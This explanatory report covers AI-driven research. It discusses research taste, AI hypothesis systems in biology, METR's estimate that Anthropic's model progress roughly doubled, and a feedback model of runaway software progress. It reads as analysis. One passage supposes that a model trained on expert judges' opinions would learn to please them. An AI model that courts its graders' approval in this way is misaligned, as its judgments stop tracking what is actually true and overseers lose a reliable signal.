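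Results from inside companies also suggest that the headline number exaggerates what AI can do in ordinary research. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are less difficult and easier to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the lengths of task that models complete 80% of the time, and found that estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

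Naam's ratios rely on converting scores from other benchmarks into time horizons, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. Poor taste is only one possible reason for the rest. An employee's task may depend on old code, undocumented decisions or a conversation that the model never saw, and a talented newcomer would struggle with it too.

### Learning taste

Anthropic thinks that research taste might be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. Models once could not explain why a joke was funny, solve riddles that play on language or work out what another person believes, and they learned to do all three. The comparison is encouraging but not very close, because almost anyone can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke makes sense, while it may take years to learn whether a research direction was good.

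The other view is that feedback on research taste is too slow and scarce for reinforcement learning to teach it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of work might not have accelerated as much. Anthropic also accepts that more computing power and data might not give models the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that this might require a new kind of model.

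Expert opinions are fairly easy to collect. For every five questions, each of the ten researchers behind TASTE spent 90 minutes scoring proposals and another 60 discussing them. In total, they spent about 90 hours, or roughly one hour for each pair in the final test. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, this work would cost $13,500. An AI company could easily pay for a hundred times as many judgments, if it could find enough experienced people.

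A model trained on judges' opinions would learn to please them, even though they often disagree and may all be wrong. The experiments by Si and colleagues make this a practical concern. Judgments based on finished projects would be much better, but in that study each project took more than 100 hours.

AI systems could generate some of this feedback themselves. Agents already run thousands of small experiments, each of which pairs an idea with a result. A model trained on these records could learn things its developers do not know, as the surprises in the weak-to-strong experiment suggest. Companies also have private records of abandoned ideas, which published papers mostly leave out. Anthropic's next-step test shows how a company can search these records for decisions that turned out badly, and the same method could be used to collect training examples.

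Tactical taste, such as judging whether a small experiment is worth running or where a bug is, should be easier for AI to learn because researchers find out within hours or days whether they were right. The 2025 study of competing methods showed that a model can learn from thousands of such outcomes. The same training would probably help at least somewhat with larger decisions, since choosing a direction depends partly on a good sense of what will work. Even tactical taste alone would speed up AI research a good deal, because researchers learn more from the same chips when they pick better experiments.

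Strategic taste is harder to train in this way. The results of a new research programme may depend on years of work by other people, and the value of a new question may be unclear until somebody has answered it. Human scientists learn from very few such examples, since even a long career includes only a limited number of major projects. They also learn from mentors, arguments and the history of their field, much of which is in the text that models read. Some people clearly develop strategic taste from this scarce feedback, but it is not known whether machines that learn differently can do the same.

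*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, a 2026 paper by Tong and colleagues, does not settle whether AI can do so, because it measures taste by citations, which go to whatever a field already finds interesting. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. If METR's researchers adopted an evaluation that a model had designed, that would be a fairly clear sign of progress, because they would be choosing it for their own work.

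## Discovery in biology, where answers must come from the laboratory

Biologists usually have to test an idea on molecules, cells, animals or people to find out whether it is right. These tests can take from days to years, so even an AI system with excellent ideas might not speed up biology very much.

AI has already changed biology once. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and working out one shape by experiment could take years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins from their chains alone, often about as accurately as an experiment. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025) notes that this work won a Nobel Prize and raised hopes of faster drug discovery. But people had posed the problem decades earlier, measured the shapes that AlphaFold learned from, and designed the program.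 Newer systems, which use language models, propose their own hypotheses.

### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist is a team of AI agents built on its Gemini models. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Some agents then search the literature and propose hypotheses, while others criticise the proposals and rewrite or combine the better ones. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in Nature in May 2026, calls this cycle "generate, debate, evolve".

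The agents decide which hypotheses are better by holding a tournament, with Elo ratings like those of chess players. A model compares two hypotheses at a time, and the winner takes points from the loser, with more points for an unexpected win. In the standard version of the Elo system, a hypothesis that leads another by *d* points should beat it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 200-point lead therefore means winning about 76% of the time. The agents build on the highest-rated hypotheses in the next round.

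The co-scientist rates hypotheses through tournaments, much as chess players are rated, but a model decides which hypothesis wins. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that this amounts to one model grading another. The grading model could have the same weakness as the human reviewers in experiments by Si and colleagues, who rated AI ideas lower once somebody had tried them. The survey nevertheless treats the co-scientist as a rare case because laboratory tests supported some of its hypotheses.

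### The gene-transfer test

The co-scientist's best-known test was about how genes move between bacteria. A typical phage, a virus that infects bacteria, has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of parasitic DNA that sit in the chromosomes of bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. In Imperial's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, Penadés calls them "a parasite of a parasite", since they exploit phages. cf-PICIs build their own heads but have no tails.

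The blog post *ay ay ay ai* explains that Penadés's laboratory already knew that phages supplied the missing tails. But a phage tail normally fits only a narrow range of bacteria, and cf-PICIs occur in many species. After years of experiments, the team found that cf-PICIs enter new hosts by taking tails from many kinds of phage, and that they can even pick up loose tails outside cells.

According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the team had not yet published this finding because a patent was pending, so the co-scientist had no access to it. The scientists asked it how cf-PICIs could spread across species. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues assessed the top five hypotheses in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025)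 and found that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories. Penadés said that all five made sense and that his team was now working on one it had never considered.

### What the scientists gave away

The co-scientist had most of the pieces of the answer. It received a 2023 paper in which the same team showed that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, and it is a fairly short step from there to suggesting that they take tails from many kinds of phage. Penadés has said that everything the system needed was already in print, but in different places.

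The scientists may have been slow to take that step because they wrongly assumed that cf-PICIs could acquire tails only from phages infecting the same cell, which would have limited cf-PICIs to a narrow range of hosts. The co-scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked this apparent limit. Newcomers to a field sometimes succeed for the same reason, but overlooking apparent limits is not a dependable method.

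The question also contained a hint, because it identified the wide range of hosts as the thing to explain. Noticing that a fact needs explaining can be the hardest part of a discovery. The people who wrote the question knew the answer, so they could have steered the system without meaning to. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* says the system put forward the hypothesis entirely on its own, but that is true only of the last step.

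Comparing two days with several years is also unfair to the humans, because the co-scientist produced a hypothesis, while the team spent much of its time testing its own. If the team had received the co-scientist's list at the start, it would still have had to do the experiments, without knowing that the first hypothesis was right.

Even so, the result is impressive. It is a small counterexample to Zahavy's view that language models cannot invent explanations for surprising facts. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* presents the match as a sign that the system generates hypotheses as well as experts do. One question is too little evidence for that, especially when the people who posed it already knew it had a neat answer.

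### Hypotheses without a known answer

Tests on problems that nobody has solved are more convincing, though slower. In one project, researchers asked the co-scientist for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, then tried its suggestions on organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown in the laboratory. Two of the drug classes it suggested reduced the scarring, according to PsyPost. The researchers had told it to look at epigenomic mechanisms, the chemical changes that alter a gene's activity without altering its DNA. Gary Peltz, who worked on the study, said the prompt specified both the research area and the experimental methods.

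A project on leukaemia was similarly narrow. Scientists asked the system for an existing drug that might work against one form of the disease, named the cells in which it should work, and asked for concentrations to test. The system had to choose a promising candidate within a plan that people had made, which mostly takes tactical taste.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes a looser collaboration with a scientist named Bryant. While reading the co-scientist's output, she noticed that it had prioritized a protein she had not considered. She added unpublished data, and over several exchanges the suggestions narrowed to particular amino acids, the building blocks of the protein. Her team is now building cell lines with those amino acids changed, so the idea has not yet been tested.

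### Robin and a cause of blindness

The strongest AI-originated finding published in 2026 came from Robin, a system built by the research organisation FutureHouse. Two of its agents search the literature and a third analyses data. The team chose to apply it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of permanent sight loss with few treatments (Ghareeb, *Robin*, 2026). Robin then selected the approach to treating the disease.

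Robin proposed helping the cells of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer at the back of the eye, to do more phagocytosis, the process by which they swallow and break down waste. It then suggested drugs that might have this effect. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* describes what happened next:

1. A compound called Y-27632 worked in the first round of tests.
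2. Robin proposed measuring which genes the compound made more active. Its analysis picked out ABCA1, the gene for a pump that removes fats from cells.
3. Using these results, Robin suggested a second round of drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.
4. Further experiments confirmed that ripasudil increased phagocytosis.

Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* reports that humans did the laboratory work, and human analysts confirmed Robin's data analysis. But Robin proposed the strategy, the drug and the follow-up experiment. It also changed its suggestions in response to results, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly.

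Ripasudil was a plausible candidate because it blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632, and eye doctors already used drugs of this type for other conditions. The experiments showed only that it changed how cells behave in a dish. *Robin*, the preprint by Ghareeb and Chang (2025), announced "a novel treatment". The abstract of the Nature version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), refers instead to "promising therapeutic candidates" and adds a second one, KL001. The later wording is more accurate, because nobody yet knows whether either drug would save a patient's sight. Nature Asia reports that both would need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

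### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a finding that had a less specific starting point but weaker confirmation. The company's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports. They used about 216 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI's agents used on the Millennium problems.

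The main finding came from a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. The agent noticed an oddity and decided to pursue it, which is closer to choosing a question than anything in the co-scientist's gene-transfer test.

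Human scientists then did all the laboratory work. They found that bacteria transcribe the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) calls this an autonomous discovery. Critics quoted in *Media Monitor* (2026) reply that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports the critics, since its repeats puzzled biologists for years before anyone could use them.

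The finding may not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had shared its research with Claude. Anthropic denies that Claude trained on users' conversations, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) found no evidence that settled the matter. If Anthropic is right, the agents independently spotted in less than a day something that specialists had thought worth years of study, which would be a sign of good judgment even though the specialists had noticed it first.

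AI may already match the best people on biological tasks that can be scored in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude can design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, as well as leading human experts or better. Like the NanoGPT contests, this task is well specified, but someone has to make each protein and measure how well it binds.

### How much the laboratory limits speed

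Suppose a project takes ten months, with four spent on thinking and six in the laboratory. If the thinking were instant, the laboratory work would still take six months, so the project would run only about 1.7 times as fast.

Better thinking can also reduce laboratory work. If the team has five possible explanations, exactly one of them right, and tests them one at a time in random order, at two months each, it will find the right one on the third test on average, which accounts for the six months. An AI that always ranked the right explanation first would cut the laboratory work to one two-month experiment, and if thinking were also instant, the project would run five times as fast. The co-scientist's ranking therefore matters as much as its ideas.

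Testing all five explanations at once would save as much time, but would require five experiments instead of an average of three. Parallel work is less useful when each experiment depends on the last. Robin based its second round of drugs on the results of the first, so it could not have run both rounds at the same time.

Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold often gives biologists a protein's shape in minutes, which frees laboratory time for other questions. But AlphaFold was trained on a huge collection of measured protein shapes. No comparable data exist for most of what happens in a living cell, let alone a patient, so better simulators will first need more experiments.

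Robots can shorten the delays between experiments because they work at night and don't need a meeting to decide what to do next. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that combines language models and automated reasoning with a robot called Eve. The system finds questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and uses them to refine its next ideas. Ross King, who leads the work, says human scientists are still essential for setting priorities and interpreting the results.

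Yeast suits this approach because it is cheap and can double in about 90 minutes. Many human cells take a day or more to divide, and automation cannot speed that up. Most of the best-known AI systems also still need people to do the physical work. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude may one day run laboratory equipment but does not yet.

### Clinical trials

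Drugs show the limit most clearly because they have to be tested on people. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. The company said in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026) that the drug's Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, had begun on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

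Insilico announced the molecule in early 2021, after about 18 months of work. If regulators approve it in 2029 or 2030, testing will have taken roughly nine years. Even if AI had produced the molecule instantly, the process would have been only about 15% shorter.

AI could still increase the number of new drugs without making any of them arrive sooner. Around nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI helped researchers choose better targets and molecules, and the failure rate fell to eight in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. It will take years to find out whether AI can do this, since few drugs developed with it have reached late-stage trials.

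People disagree about how far such limits would hold back a much more capable AI. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) imagines an AI that could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Some people expect it to lead soon to superhuman systems that could produce centuries' worth of technology within months. Others expect the change to take years, because machines would first have to automate physical work too. Sceptics expect only a modest speed-up. The speed would depend largely on how many experiments a very good thinker could avoid. The co-scientist and Robin suggest that AI can already help to choose experiments, but neither comes close to making them unnecessary.

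The main physical limit on research into AI itself is computing power, because its experiments run on chips and don't require growing cells or following patients.

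## How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from a METR team that worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

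Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, until then, most of what the public knew about the technology and its risks had come from the companies themselves.

### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

No single benchmark can track years of progress, because models soon go from scoring almost nothing on it to scoring almost full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and it predicts that the model's score on the benchmark will be

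1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is a number specific to the benchmark that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This is much like the Elo system, with benchmarks as the opponents, and models do not all have to take the same tests. Anthropic has its own version, called AECI, which relies mostly on the company's internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

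METR plotted the AECI scores of Anthropic's models over time, dating unreleased models by the day most employees could use them so that they fit on the same timeline as public ones. It then calculated an acceleration factor by dividing the slope of the trend after October 2025 by the slope before it. Its main estimate of the factor is 1.9. A re-analysis of METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent slope at about 29 points a year, so the earlier slope would have been about 15. At the recent rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the earlier rate.

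dprkay notes that a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. Doubling the slope of the index therefore roughly halves the doubling time. If a company's time horizons had been doubling every eight months, they would now double every four.

### How firm the factor of two is

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Nobody can directly measure how much harder one benchmark is than another. If the newest benchmarks are only slightly harder than the old ones, the models that beat them have improved only slightly. Anthropic's models are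 also close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes the best models harder to tell apart.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

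A blogger suggests a third in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running notes. Anthropic may have benefited from the training method behind reasoning models a year after OpenAI did. Companies train these models to work through a problem before answering, and around the time they introduced them, in 2024, the industry's best scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast. The blogger found that this speed-up came mostly from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the frontier's pace again, it should now be moving at four times its original speed, and it isn't.

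This is the best reason to doubt that AI caused the speed-up, partly because anyone can check it against public data. It fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. METR saw internal data on the reinforcement learning behind Anthropic's reasoning models and still judged that AI was the main cause by October 2026, but METR could not publish most of that evidence.

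Another possibility is that Anthropic's models made one big jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, scored far above the earlier trend in April 2026. Data from public models alone could fit a single jump, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and reports that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. If so, progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently.

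All these estimates are above 1, so Anthropic's models are probably improving faster than before, but the data cannot show whether the factor is nearer 1.5 or 2. The difference matters because a doubling caused by AI is a threshold in the company's safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed it.

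### AI, staff and chips

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now making progress twice as fast as before, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

There is no second Anthropic without AI to compare with, so METR considered the other possible causes of the acceleration one at a time. Based on its data on training compute, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring was harder to rule out. One researcher called it probably the biggest factor, and dprkay counts two mentions of it among the eleven researchers METR quotes. But Anthropic was already growing before October 2025, and that growth helped sustain the earlier rate of progress. Hiring would explain an acceleration only if the company had started adding researchers faster, or hiring better ones.

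In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. This may be one way AI is helping, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR calls its 80% figure substantially uncertain.

A company also needs chips for its experiments, which is a different use from training its main models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% gives AI credit for what those extra chips did. He uses a simple model of progress in algorithms:

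progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI made researchers three times as productive, they would have three times as many ideas to test, and Anthropic would have good reason to triple the chips available for experiments. The extra labour would speed up progress by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8, and the extra chips by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, for a combined factor of three. AI would account for 55% of this gain and chips for 45%, which reduces METR's 80% to 44%.

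Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic could get those chips when it wanted them. It would have had to buy them or take them from customers and training runs, and nobody outside the company knows how many it added. If experiments run short of chips in the future, part of the speed-up will disappear, however good the models are at writing code. One could still say that AI caused the whole gain, since the chips would have been less useful without it.

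### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report without METR's agreement, and METR could say that information had been removed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

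Outsiders can therefore argue about the AECI graph, but they cannot examine METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and outsiders cannot test that finding either. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle these questions, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

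Readers have to rely on METR's judgment, so its independence matters. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could cost it access to companies in future. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was probably not trying to confirm what it already believed.

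### Code, surveys and the work Claude leads

Other measures of how much AI helps Anthropic give much larger numbers, but they are further removed from progress:

| Measure | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Share of code written by Claude, September 2026 | Over 90% | |
| Code per contributor, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2021–2024 |
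| Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times | 2024 |
| Staff survey, median estimate of own output | 4 times | Working without AI |
| Informal staff polls, October 2026, average | About 12 times as fast | Working without AI |
| Research and development work led by Claude, August 2026 | 26% | Under 1% in February 2026 |

The 90% and 45-fold figures come from a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of speed. If engineers spent as long directing and checking Claude as they once spent writing code, Claude could write all the code without saving any time. Code per engineer is a better measure, but the 8-fold and 45-fold figures have different baselines and may define engineers differently, so one can't conclude that output rose more than fivefold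 in one quarter.

Surveys ask people to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, which is difficult. An earlier survey of heavy users, discussed by wunan, had a median estimate of 2 times and a mean above 3. The fourfold figure came later, with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if taken literally, this figure means Anthropic would be equally happy to swap AI for technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, thought a gain that large was very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised one of Anthropic's earlier surveys for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

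People can even be wrong about whether AI helps at all. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned tasks to experienced open-source programmers, with AI allowed on some and not on others. They took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date. METR started a new experiment that August, but AI had become useful enough that many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this probably made AI look less helpful than it was. They also could not reliably measure how long people spent on tasks when they ran several agents at once.

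Anthropic's 26% figure is more relevant because it concerns who leads the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that it based the estimate on ratings by its own models and that people still supervised the work. Those ratings may count too much work as led by AI. The figure also measures the amount of work rather than its importance, and a few human decisions could matter more than thousands of routine tasks. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have run only 1.35 times as fast.

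### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what the eightfold increase in code might mean for research. In his simplest model, a researcher's output depends on code *C* and on everything else *N*, such as thinking, reading and talking to colleagues:

output = *C*^0.5 × *N*^0.5

The exponents come from his assumption that researchers spent about half their time coding before AI. If code increases eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

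Kwa found that the answer hardly changes even if extra code is nearly worthless without extra ideas, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly. They would then spend less time coding, so total code could have increased eightfold only if AI had made each hour of coding extremely productive. In his most extreme case of this kind, coding is at least 23 times as fast, and researchers benefit mainly by having more time for other work.

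The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In METR's early experiment, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4, and output rises by a factor of only 2.1. People also write code they would never have bothered with before. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that Claude might use 1.5 times as many lines and that half the new code might have very little value. The code would then have increased by a real factor of about 2.7, and output by only 1.6. Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it.

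Even a researcher who works 2.8 times as fast has to wait for experiments to run. Tadepalli's formula uses an exponent of 0.55 for labour, which comes from Greenblatt. With no extra chips, progress would then speed up by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. So even with eight times as much code, progress could easily be less than twice as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, did a similar calculation in reverse, working back from METR's factor of two to how much AI must be helping researchers. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If only algorithms are improving faster than before, their pace has to more than double for total progress to double. For example, if each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and compute still does, algorithms would have to contribute three units to bring the total from two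 to four. She then assumed that labour and chips for experiments matter equally to improving algorithms, so the gain in labour has to be roughly the square of the gain in algorithms. If algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive.

Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and researchers need ever more help to maintain the new pace. This is close to the 12-fold average in the staff polls, so employees may feel 12 times as fast while the models improve only twice as fast. But the match only weakly supports either number. METR considered the polls very loose evidence because staff voted with emoji in a chat program, and Cotra's estimate depends heavily on her assumptions. For example, if part of the speed-up came from extra chips for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects,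 researchers would need much less help.

### Speeding up without elite AI

A company can double its pace of research while people still make all the important choices. Suppose a team thinks of ten promising ideas a month but has time to code only three, which it picks more or less at random. If AI lets the team try all ten, the team will make discoveries about three times as fast. The AI needs no research taste for this, and the team's ideas don't have to get any better.

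Much of what happened at Anthropic seems to fit this description. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting such contributions could come soon. In April, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was speeding up engineering more than research judgment. This agrees with the shadow evaluations, in which agents were good at engineering but poor at judging what to investigate.

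Some evidence suggests that AI is doing more than coding. In Kwa's simplest model, researchers would need to produce 100 times as much useful code to become ten times as productive through coding alone. Even the 45-fold increase in code, with every line counted as useful, would make them less than seven times as productive. If Cotra's estimate of ten is right, AI must also be helping with other parts of research, such as planning experiments or interpreting results. The rise in the share of work that Claude leads, from under 1% to 26% in six months, also suggests this. But that help would only need to be competent, since Anthropic's researchers can reject bad suggestions and pursue good ones.

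If AI's main strength remains engineering, its effect on research speed should eventually level off as teams work through the good ideas they previously lacked the time to code. If research then sped up much more without a matching increase in chips or staff, that would suggest AI had begun to supply better ideas or choose better experiments.

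## Would expert-level AI researchers set off runaway progress?

Anthropic's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before, though people still direct the research. If AI systems did all of it, each improvement would also make them better researchers, so they could make the next one sooner. But discoveries get harder as a field uses up its easy ideas. Progress would run away if the AI researchers improved faster than the problems got harder. Otherwise, it would eventually slow down.

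Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, expresses this contest as a simple formula. A software intelligence explosion is runaway AI progress from better algorithms, without more chips. Eth and Davidson hold the number of chips fixed because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while new chips take much longer to design and make.

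### The feedback model

Call a company's level of software *S*. Software here means everything except chips that makes AI more capable or cheaper to run, including algorithms, training data and the programs around a model. When *S* doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful thinking, through more copies of the AI, better copies or both. Call all the research effort that has ever gone into software *E*. The model is

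*S* ∝ *E*ʳ

where *r* is the number of times software doubles when total effort doubles. Whether progress runs away follows in three steps:

1. Doubling *S* requires multiplying *E* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before.
2. Once AI does all the research, its effort each month is proportional to *S*, so it doubles whenever *S* does.
3. With twice the effort available each month, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

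If *r* is above 1, the doublings get faster. If it is below 1, they get slower. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 5 doublings in the first year |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6 doublings in the first year |
| 1 | 1 | 12 doublings in the first year |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | Infinite progress after about 9 months |
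| 3 | 0.63 | Infinite progress after about 3 months |

Infinite progress is impossible, so *r* would have to fall as software approached some physical limit. Even the slower cases, in which progress would "fizzle", offer limited reassurance, because with *r* at 0.8 software would still improve 64-fold in under ten months.

How long the first doubling takes depends on how much research the first fully automated workforce can do, so the formula doesn't determine it. In 2025, Forethought estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and soon millions. But an early system might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

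### Estimates of *r*

If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, the typical algorithm for large problems became about 28% more efficient each year over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an *r* of about 4. Forethought collected similar estimates for other fields, mostly from work by Epoch AI:

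| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs for logic problems like 3-SAT | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's fields, but its *r* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. Companies also improve AI after its main training, which might as much as double *r*. Counting new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, might double it again. These two adjustments gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers got more computing power every year, and researchers in this scenario would not. All three adjustments are educated guesses, and any of them could move *r* across the threshold of 1.

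The data are weak too. Researchers often measure effort by counting papers or people in one field, which leaves out work in other fields that contributed ideas. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a type of connection that came from image recognition, and a count of language papers would omit that work. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out university researchers. If the number of uncounted researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, total effort grew more slowly than measured, and the true *r* is higher than estimated.

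Progress, like effort, is hard to measure. Most estimates average the rate of progress over many years, which hides any speeding up or slowing down. Many also measure the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can afford depends on the cost of running a model.

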